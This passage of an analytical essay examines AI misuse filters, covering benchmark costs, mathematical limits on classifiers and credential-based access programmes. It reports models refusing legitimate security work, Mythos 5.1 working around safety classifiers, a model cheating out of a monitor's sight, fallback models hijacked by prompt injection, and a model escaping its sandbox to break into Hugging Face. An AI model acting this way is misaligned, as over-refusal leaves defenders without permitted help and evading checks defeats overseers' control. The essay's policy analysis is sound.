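Filters can also interfere with work they were never meant to affect. This is usually hard to measure because models with different safeguards tend to differ in other ways too. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are an exception. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes them as the same model with different levels of safeguards, so any real difference in their scores comes from the safeguards.

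Terminal-Bench 4.0 tests agents on 66 command-line tasks, with an emphasis on subjects such as computational biology, physics simulation, formal proofs and speeding up graphics processors. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The difference of 5.1 percentage points is about 8% of the Mythos score, or between three and four tasks.

The system card doesn't explain the gap between the two scores where it reports them. A footnote on the launch page, which paddo quotes, attributes the gap to "the tasks on which our earlier, less precise cyber safeguards intervened". When those safeguards intervened, the weaker Opus 4.8 took over and did worse.

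paddo concludes that the filter fired on tasks with no security content at all. That is likely for some of them, but the system card only says what the benchmark emphasises, and a few of the 66 tasks may well involve security. The word "earlier" in the footnote also suggests that Anthropic ran the test with an older filter than the one it released, in which case customers lose less than 5.1 points.

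Chance may account for part of the gap. The standard error of each score is between 1.6 and 2 points, so if the errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is between 2.3 and 2.8 points. The gap of 5.1 points is roughly two standard errors, which is only moderate evidence by itself. The known mechanism makes it much more convincing, as does a similar result for the June models, where Mythos 5 scored 45% and Fable 5 42%.

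Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same benchmark. The new model scored 8.6 points higher than Opus 5 without the filter, and 3.5 points higher with the filter. The safeguards therefore removed more than half of the advantage that customers choosing the new model would have been paying for, on tasks that mostly have nothing to do with attacks.

The filter triggers in under 5% of sessions on average, but evidently far more often in hard technical work than in ordinary conversation. Digital Applied (2026), a technology blog that analysed the June system card, reports that 20.9% of Fable 5's trials on Terminal-Bench triggered a refusal and continued with Opus 4.8. This fallback helped Fable 5's results. If the filter had ended those trials instead, Fable 5 could have lost up to a fifth of its score, but it was only slightly behind Mythos 5 on most coding tests. On two other benchmarks, OSWorld and AutomationBench,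 Fable 5.1 scored zero on every task where the safeguards intervened, according to paddo.

The fallback model has safety problems of its own. paddo quotes Anthropic's finding that Fable 5.1 with its fallbacks measures slightly less aligned than Mythos 5.1 alone, because the weaker models answer some requests that Mythos would have refused. In one prompt injection test, the system sent 64% of the requests to a weaker model. Every successful attack was against that model's responses, with none among the 2,826 responses from Fable 5.1 itself.

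This comparison makes the weaker model look somewhat worse than it is, because the filter sends it the most suspicious requests, which probably include the strongest attacks. But the user is exposed to whichever model answers, so a filter against misuse can make an honest user's agent easier to hijack. Developers could avoid this by choosing a fallback that is weak at hacking but good at resisting planted instructions, or by stopping the agent and asking the user what to do.

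### Limits that mathematics sets

Better training data and classifiers can fix many of these problems. But three mathematical results from 2026 show that certain kinds of filters cannot do some things, however well they are built. Each result depends on assumptions that a developer can sometimes avoid.

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, ICLR 2026) examines filters that have less computing power than the model they guard. Most developers want such filters, because a filter as large as the model could double the cost of every answer. The paper proves that for some language models there are harmful requests that no such filter can distinguish from harmless ones noticeably better than by guessing. The proof assumes, as much of modern cryptography does, that certain problems take a minimum amount of computing to solve by any method. In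 these cases, the model has enough computing power to work out what a request means, but the filter doesn't. The paper finds a similar barrier for filters on answers in some settings.

The theorem proves that such models and requests exist but doesn't show that they are common. Most malicious requests are in plain language that a small classifier can understand. The theorem matters most when attackers are determined, because they will look for the exceptions.

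A developer can still have a filter turn away every request that it can't fully interpret. This also blocks harmless requests that look the same, but few people are likely to need those. Another option is to use a filter as strong as the model, and to limit the computing this takes by running it only on the small share of traffic that a simpler first filter flags as suspicious. The first filter is then the weak point. Anthropic's probe has some advantage here because it uses the model's internal states, and so benefits from computing that the model has already done. The theorem covers filters outside the model, so it doesn't settle whether a probe can be reliable. The earlier bound on leaks still applies, however much computing a filter has.

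A different limit applies to defences that rewrite a prompt before the model reads it, for instance by taking out whatever seems dangerous. *The Defense Trilemma* (2026) considers three properties that a developer would want in such a defence:

- It is continuous, so similar prompts remain similar after rewriting.
- It preserves usefulness, so it leaves safe prompts exactly as they were.
- It is complete, so the model's answer to every rewritten prompt is safe.

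The paper proves that no defence has all three if one can move gradually from any prompt to any other and the harmfulness of the answer also changes gradually along the way.

A simple example shows why. Suppose that each prompt is a number x from 0 to 1, that the harm in the model's answer is also x, and that anything below 0.5 is safe. The defence leaves 0.49, 0.499 and 0.4999 unchanged because they are safe. Since it is continuous, it must also leave 0.5 unchanged, which isn't safe. The general proof uses the same reasoning: a continuous defence that leaves every safe prompt unchanged must also leave every prompt on the edge of the safe region unchanged, and those prompts aren't strictly safe.

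In the example, this does hardly any damage. If the defence replaces every x above 0.5 with 1 − x, those values become safe, and only 0.5 fails, by the smallest possible margin. To prove that a whole region of prompts stays clearly unsafe, the paper has to make stronger assumptions about how steeply harm rises near the edge.

A developer can avoid the problem by giving up a little usefulness. Suppose the defence treats 0.4 as the limit, although harm begins at 0.5. It leaves everything up to 0.4 alone and replaces any higher x with 0.8 − x, or with 0 if that is negative. No rewritten prompt is above 0.4, so every answer is safe, but the defence also alters the harmless prompts between 0.4 and 0.5. Anthropic's "safety margin" works on the same principle. According to Anthropic, people who get slightly past the classifier usually end up inside this margin and gain nothing dangerous.

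Giving up continuity is even easier. A classifier that allows one request and blocks a nearly identical one isn't continuous, so the trilemma doesn't apply to it. Real prompts also consist of separate words, with no gradual path between them. The result is therefore more relevant to defences that smoothly adjust a model's internal numbers than to the filters on Fable.

The third result, from November 2026, is that a sound guard for an undecidable rule must block infinitely many outputs that the rule permits. A guard is sound if it never lets a forbidden output through. A rule is undecidable if no program can apply it correctly in every case. Many rules about what software will do are undecidable. For example, no program can correctly determine, for every possible piece of software, whether it will ever delete a file.

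If a rule is undecidable, a sound guard that always reaches a verdict must block infinitely many permitted outputs. Suppose it blocked only 50. Somebody could then write a program that accepts an output if the guard accepts it or if it is one of those 50. This program would apply the rule correctly in every case, which is impossible for an undecidable rule. The same argument works for any finite number.

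A guard can reject infinitely many harmless programs without depriving programmers of anything important. Suppose it rejects all software that contains a command for deleting files. It will reject a harmless program in which that command is in a part that never runs, along with the infinitely many versions made by adding blank lines. But the programmer can remove the unused command and submit the program again. Usefulness depends on whether some acceptable version of each useful program gets through, which the theorem doesn't address.

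A developer can make this more likely by asking the model for a machine-checkable proof that its program is safe. The guard still rejects every safe program without a proof, but the model can often rewrite a program to make its safety easier to prove, for example by adding a check before a risky step. The theorem also assumes that outputs can be of any length. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and a table could in principle list the right verdict for each. No real computer could store such a table for useful programs, so this exception to the theorem doesn't help in practice.

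The result has little relevance to most biology requests, where the rule depends on human judgement and has no exact definition. It is relevant to agents that write and run code, because people can often state exactly what the code must not do.

### Training the model to refuse

Ball, Gluch and colleagues conclude that external filters can't fully replace a model's own judgement. Developers already train their models to decline dangerous requests, as well as using filters. According to a claim from November 2026, strong training against misuse itself causes misaligned behaviour. If so, the training that reduces the risk from malicious users also increases the risk from the model's own aims. Developers would then have a reason to rely more on filters, which don't change the model.

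The idea is plausible, because training often changes more than the behaviour it targets. In the number puzzles in the previous section, a model that was penalised for cheating when a monitor could see it learned to cheat in a way the monitor couldn't see. A model that learns to avoid dangerous subjects by being vague might likewise become less candid about other things. The comparison is loose, though, because the model in the puzzles still earned a reward for cheating undetected, while a model that declines to help with a weapon doesn't usually gain anything by being dishonest elsewhere.

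Good evidence for the claim would come from two models whose training differed only in how strongly it discouraged misuse. Researchers would compare them on tasks unrelated to misuse, such as reporting honestly on a failed piece of work. They would also have to try more than one way of teaching refusals, because a bad result might come from the method rather than the aim of discouraging misuse. Comparing Fable and Mythos wouldn't provide this evidence, because they have the same weights and therefore the same training against misuse.

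Comparisons between other models provide only weak evidence, and it does little to support the claim that training against misuse is a major cause of misalignment. If the claim were true, we might expect a model that cooperates more readily with misuse to behave better in other respects. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 cooperates with misuse somewhat more readily than Opus 5. Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to ignore explicit constraints or to say falsely that it had finished a task, but its overall score for misaligned behaviour was slightly worse than that of Opus 5. This comparison is partly circular, because Anthropic's audits count cooperation with misuse as misaligned behaviour. The two models also differ in size, data and many other respects.

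Filters can lead to bad behaviour without any such training. While monitoring its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or faulty permission checks. Together with a few similar incidents, these made up less than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored. The model was trying to complete the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. An agent that has learned to finish its work may treat a mistaken block like any other obstacle, such as a missing file. A filter with fewer false positives may therefore reduce misalignment as well as make the model more useful.

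## Checking who is asking

When an attacker and an honest user type the same request, only evidence from outside the conversation can distinguish them. A security practitioner at AppSec Santa (2026), whose work Claude had blocked, gives the example of asking how attackers steal login tokens. The question reads the same whether the user is writing a detection rule or an attack.

### Evidence that an attacker can copy

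*Safeguards Based on Copyable Context Cannot Provide Reliable Safety for LLMs*, a paper from July 2026, proves how much a developer loses without such evidence. A safeguard must allow or refuse a request before anyone sees how the user uses the answer. It can rely on the wording of the request and the earlier conversation, but an attacker can imitate both.

In a simple version of the argument, let q be the average help that honest users get with some dual-use task, on a scale where 1 means a complete answer every time. Let ρ be the least help an attacker gets from any useful answer, per unit of help that answer gives an honest user. An attacker who copies an honest user's request and history gets the same answers with the same probabilities, so attackers get at least ρq.

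Suppose an engineer wants to know whether a flaw is dangerous. A working exploit would answer her question and give an attacker everything they want, so it is worth 1 to each. A written assessment might also answer her question but be worth only 0.25 to the attacker, who still has to build the exploit. If these are the only useful answers, ρ is 0.25. A developer who wants to help honest users 80% of the time then has to give attackers help worth at least 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. To keep attackers down to 0.05, the developer can answer only one honest request in five. If the engineer's company won't fix anything without a working exploit, ρ is 1 and attackers get as much help as she does.

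The paper calls this a trilemma between useful capability, reliable safety and open access. If the developer will tolerate at most ε of help to attackers, and anyone can present the evidence the safeguard uses, then ρq can't exceed ε, so q has to be small on tasks where ρ is large. A developer can give up usefulness, as Anthropic did when it blocked most biology questions, accept the risk, as the makers of open-weight models do, or stop treating all users alike.

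Better design can still help within the trilemma, because ρ depends on what the model is allowed to produce. A service that returns a patch instead of an exploit lowers ρ without checking identity. The floor also applies only to the worst case, where an attacker imitates honest users perfectly. An ordinary filter still stops careless attackers because they give themselves away, though the careful ones are probably the most dangerous.

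### What a credential changes

A credential helps if attackers find it hard to copy and if it predicts what people will do with the answer. Let h be the share of honest users who have one and s the share of attackers who do. If the developer answers only people with the credential, the floor falls from ρq to

ρq × s/h,

as long as q is no greater than h. Take the employer's confirmation from the earlier example, which 90% of honest users and 5% of attackers had. The developer can give the written assessment to everyone who has the confirmation, so q is 0.9 and attackers get 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.0125. Without the confirmation, the same help to honest users would give attackers 0.225, which is 18 times as much.

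Helping the honest users who have no credential gives attackers much more help than helping those who have one. If the developer also answers half of the people without a credential, q rises from 0.9 to 0.95, but the average help attackers get rises from 0.0125 to about 0.13, because 95% of attackers are in that group. The developer will therefore be reluctant to make exceptions, even in sympathetic cases.

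The paper also identifies a stronger condition that removes the floor completely. In this simple version, the condition is s = 0, meaning that nobody who would misuse the answer can hold the credential. A passport or an employer's letter can't guarantee that, since it shows who someone is but is only weak evidence of what they will do. Credentials therefore reduce the help that attackers get, often by a lot, but don't eliminate it.

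### Stolen credentials and dishonest insiders

Credential theft is the easier problem. *When One Leak Pays Forever* (2026), a cryptography paper about insiders who leak decryption keys, distinguishes secrets that stay useful after a leak from secrets that work in only one context. The same distinction applies to passwords and access keys for AI models. Anthropic requires members of its Cyber Verification Program who use access keys to replace them at least every seven days. A thief who steals such a key at a random moment can use it for three and a half days on average, versus six months for a key that lasts a year. From December 15, 2026, even the program's lowest tier will require phishing-resistant login and will no longer accept long-lived keys.

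None of this stops an employee who passes every login check. *When One Leak Pays Forever* points out that locking a key inside a device that can't export it isn't enough, because an insider can hand the device to a buyer. Similarly, an employee with access to a less restricted model can lend out her account or type in the buyer's questions herself.

Limiting the number of users helps somewhat. If one in 1,000 approved people would sell their access, a team of 75 has a 7% chance of including at least one, and a team of 25 has a 2.5% chance. Anthropic caps teams at those sizes in its two upper tiers, where it also requires background checks and devices that the organisation controls. The program normally requires data retention so that Anthropic can look for misuse after granting access.

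Prompt injection can get around credentials, because a hijacked agent acts with the verified engineer's permissions and faces fewer filters. Anthropic's upper tiers also require controls on outgoing network traffic, which limit what such an agent can send out.

### Matching answers to credentials

Wybitul (2025), in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, proposes a general design. The developer defines risk categories, such as advanced virology, and publishes which verification each one requires. A classifier then sorts the model's answers:

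1. Harmless answers go to everyone without any check.
2. Answers in a risk category go only to users with the matching verification. Anyone else gets a refusal that explains which verification they need.
3. In borderline cases, the model keeps answering, and the system keeps more detailed records for later review.
4. The model refuses clearly harmful requests whoever makes them.

Wybitul suggests starting with two levels. Most uses would need no verification, while advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would need proof that the user belongs to an institution. An outside company would check the user's work email and ask an authorised representative to confirm the affiliation. Wybitul also suggests building the classifier into the model as a gated module that would trigger the check when activated, but nobody has tested this on a large model.

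This design makes the classifier's job easier because it only has to recognise that an answer is about virology, not guess why somebody wants it. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) tested probes of a model's internal states on harmful requests and on harmless ones with similar wording, and concluded that they can detect risk but can't judge context. Wybitul's scheme relies on the credential for that context.

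Wybitul's scheme also makes it harder to split a forbidden question into innocent pieces. Someone who wants a virus to escape the immune system might ask which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A filter that looks for bad intent has no good reason to block that question. Under the scheme, it falls into the virology category, so an attacker without an affiliation can't get answers to the pieces either.

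However, a curious student or a retired doctor might ask the same question. The paper's title is too strong, because the scheme only shifts the burden from experts to people without an institution. Wybitul concedes that the scheme raises problems of privacy and unequal access, and that false positives will annoy users. The burden is smallest in fields where nearly everyone with a serious need has an employer who can vouch for them.

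### Context that no model can see

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI safety is not a model property* that developers are wrong to look for safety in the model itself. Their main example is phishing, where a criminal sends an email that tricks the reader into opening a malicious link. The email may contain only a deadline and a request to click. The harm is in the web page behind the link, which is not part of the model's input. A developer could therefore stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all.

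With disinformation, too, the harm depends on how people use a model's output. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy 50 times as much as false information did. Even if a model wrote only true sentences, someone else could add the misleading context. Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used.

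Narayanan and Kapoor's argument supports looking beyond the text, but it also shows that credentials are of little use for a task like writing an email. No developer will ask for proof of employment before helping with one, and a verified marketing firm could still include a malicious link. They would rather put the defences where the harm arrives, for instance in email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses.

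They also recommend looking at an account's whole history, because an investigator can learn far more from hundreds of requests than from one. Suppose that each of an account's requests is only 1.2 times as likely to come from an attacker as from an honest user. One such request is almost no evidence of an attack, but fifty of them, if they are independent, are about 9,000 times as likely to come from an attacker. A patient attacker can imitate an honest history, but has to use the account mostly for harmless work to do so.

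Their argument about biology looks weaker now. They argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet and that the hard part is the laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) finds that language models greatly improved novices' performance on computer-based biology tasks, often to the level of experts or beyond, and that the models' safeguards did little to hinder them. The tests involved no laboratory work, so the claim that this is the hard part still stands. The paper also suggests that a plausible wrong answer often hinders a novice more than a refusal, which just sends a determined person elsewhere. But checking credentials seems much better, because wrong answers would also mislead every honest student who asked.

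### The schemes in use

Anthropic started with two programmes. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos to a group of organisations that secure critical software, and the first version of the Cyber Verification Program offered other professionals a single level of access. In September 2026, approval for the program lifted the default block on basic penetration testing and on hunting for bugs that companies pay outsiders to find, according to Anthropic's email *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026). In October, Anthropic replaced the single level with three tiers (*Expanding the Cyber Verification Program*, 2026).

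| Tier | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Most users allowed | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to incidents, analysing malware, confirming that flaws are real | Organisations, and individuals with a paid plan | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and other attack tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
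| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and flight software | Organisations, each reviewed together with the US government | 25 | None |

An engineer who only has to confirm a flaw needs the first tier, and a colleague whose job is writing exploits needs the second. Anthropic advises companies to keep the tiers in separate workspaces and to give each employee no more access than the job requires. In every tier it forbids extortion, denial-of-service attacks and mass destruction of data, among other things. It also forbids any request with a stated malicious intent, though this rule will catch only attackers who reveal their intent.

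By default, members may use the models only on their own organisation's systems. A security firm needs further approval to use them for clients. In what Anthropic calls a managed service, the firm's staff run Claude and give the client only finished work, such as a report or repaired code, never the model's raw output. This lowers ρ for the client and keeps the credential with people Anthropic has checked.

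OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*, individuals can verify their identity, companies can request access for a team, and those who give further proof that they are defenders can ask for higher tiers. By April the programme offered GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work than the standard model and can analyse compiled software without the source code, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. A hospital needs that analysis to check a supplier's equipment, and Anthropic's public filter blocks it. OpenAI still prohibits stealing data, creating malware, and destructive or unauthorised testing.

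Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reported in April that about 40 organisations were getting Anthropic's Mythos Preview, while OpenAI planned to open its cyber tools to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. In the formula, a wider scheme raises h, the share of honest users it serves, but probably raises s too. Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach by accepting individuals in its lowest tier.

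Verified access for biologists is further behind than access for cybersecurity workers. The Cyber Verification Program leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place for every member, so a vaccine researcher needs the separate Life Sciences Verification Program. In August 2026, Anthropic was still working with the US government to build access for biologists and had enrolled the first participants. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* later described the safeguards on Mythos 5.1, which is available only through trusted access, as suited to work in both cybersecurity and the life sciences.

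Checking a biologist may be easier than checking a hacker, since serious work with pathogens needs a laboratory and most laboratories belong to institutions. But a mistake could be far worse. For the most dangerous questions, where a single misuse might start a pandemic, even a small s is too large, and refusing everyone may be the right policy.

### Refusals in the middle of an investigation

In July 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its sandbox during a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts open-weight models. OpenAI had removed the model's guardrails for the test. Hugging Face's engineers had 17,600 intrusion records to go through and asked Claude Opus and Fable to analyse the attacker's commands and code, but the models refused most of these requests. The engineers, quoted in TechTarget's *Security vendors turn to multi-model, open AI to bypass guardrails*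 (2026), wrote that the guardrails did not distinguish between analysing an exploit and using one. They switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which they ran on their own computers.

*The safety penalty* (Bianco, 2026), an article for Cisco's security research group Talos, uses the case to argue that safeguards now favour attackers. The switch delayed Hugging Face's response, and most companies couldn't have switched because they have no experience of running such models. Attackers avoid this delay because they can pick a model that doesn't refuse. Bianco wants security teams to measure how often their models refuse, and to keep a fallback ready or choose a model that never refuses.

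Cisco sells security products, and this is one incident at an unusual company. Still, it is a very clear case of harm from a safeguard, because the request was urgent and honest and the refusal protected nobody. Anthropic's October tiers partly address the problem, since Defense Access unlocks incident response and malware analysis, but a company that applies on the day of an attack may wait two days. Wybitul's advice to publish the requirements, so that people can get verified in advance, matters most for this kind of work.

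Anthropic warns that even approved members may still meet "model refusals and classifier blocks for allowed security work" while it refines the safeguards. Verification adjusts the filters, but the model may also have learned in training to decline such requests. The user caps could also cut off a team that adds people during an emergency. If a company in one of the upper tiers exceeds its limit, which includes every administrator, all its workspaces lose access until it is back within the limit.

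People outside the programme have had a harder time. In *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes being blocked in April after asking about new configuration options in Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a developer of security software complained that most requests to Claude through the coding tool Cursor were blocked. Anthropic referred the developer to Cursor, which had no way to apply to the programme. Such complaints don't show how common the problem is, because people rarely post about requests that worked.

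### The move to open-weight models

Security companies have started to design products that work around AI models' refusals. TechTarget reports that in July, 15 of them founded the Agentic SOC Alliance, which proposes that security products keep their data and rules separate from any one AI model, so that a product can pass a task to another model when the first one declines. At the security firm ExtraHop, staff asked AI agents to investigate attacks on a flaw in Windows, and many models refused. The models differed in which requests they refused, and one refused however the staff worded the request.

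Companies that look for vulnerabilities would probably want several models even if none ever refused their requests. Palo Alto Networks, another security firm, found that no single model detected more than 40% of the vulnerabilities in its tests, and that the leading models found surprisingly different ones.

Customers' move to open-weight models weakens the case for strict safeguards in two ways. A developer can't monitor a customer who has left, and attackers can leave too, so they will use whichever model helps them most. Suppose an open-weight model already gives attackers 0.15 of what they want. Cutting a closed model's help from 0.2 to 0.15 then reduces the help they can get, but cutting it further, to 0.0125, doesn't, and may still inconvenience honest users. Narayanan and Kapoor make the same point when they ask developers to measure how much risk a model adds to what already exists.

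Bianco thinks open-weight models have closed most of the gap in reasoning that used to make closed models worth using despite their guardrails. If so, the verification programmes should cover only the abilities that are unique to the newest closed models, and shift to newer ones as open models catch up. Anthropic's decision to let every user search source code for flaws was a step in that direction.

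### Who can't get in

Large, established companies find it easiest to prove who they are. For Red Team Access, an in-house team has to document its company's security programme, such as with a recent certificate from an auditor or a bug bounty that has run for at least a year. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent credit for discovering a flaw. Without either, it needs at least two certified testers and a business registration at least a year old, which shuts out new firms and consultants who work alone. Individuals can't get beyond Defense Access, however skilled they are. Cursor's staff told a user in a thread about the *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program* that verification through Cursor's platform was available to enterprise teams but not to people on individual plans.

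Access also depends on an applicant's location. ERP Today's *life sciences AI* reports that Mythos 5 stayed restricted to approved US organisations when the US government lifted its export controls on Anthropic's models. The October programme is wider, but Anthropic still considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that somebody could compel the applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers.

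These factors are sensible predictors of misuse, and a safeguard that ignored them would let in more attackers. But they describe an applicant's surroundings, which an honest defender can't change. A safeguard that relies on them refuses a hospital's security team because its government might seize the team's access, even though the team has done nothing wrong and may face more attacks than most.

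Anthropic replies that it wants to give defenders these abilities as widely as it responsibly can. It says it is working with the US government to make more organisations eligible, including in other countries. Applicants for a higher tier get a lower one while they wait, if they qualify for it. Those Anthropic turns down can keep using the public models and apply again after seven days. OpenAI has also committed $10 million in credits to teams with a record of fixing flaws in open-source software and critical infrastructure, and Hoodline (2026) describes an Anthropic package of credits and training for US states, cities and counties with few security staff.

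Credits help a small team only if it already has access. Managed services are more promising for teams that can't get access, since a small hospital can hire a verified firm to repair its code without qualifying for anything itself. The hospital still has to find and pay a firm that Anthropic has approved and that is willing to work in its country.

Verification also requires those who pass to give up some privacy. Individuals who apply to Anthropic submit a government identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic says that Persona, an identity-checking company, holds these images and that Anthropic can view them when needed, for instance to review an appeal. It also says it doesn't train models on them. Most engineers will accept these terms, but a researcher who investigates her own government's spyware may have good reason not to, since Anthropic allows disclosure in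 response to valid legal demands.
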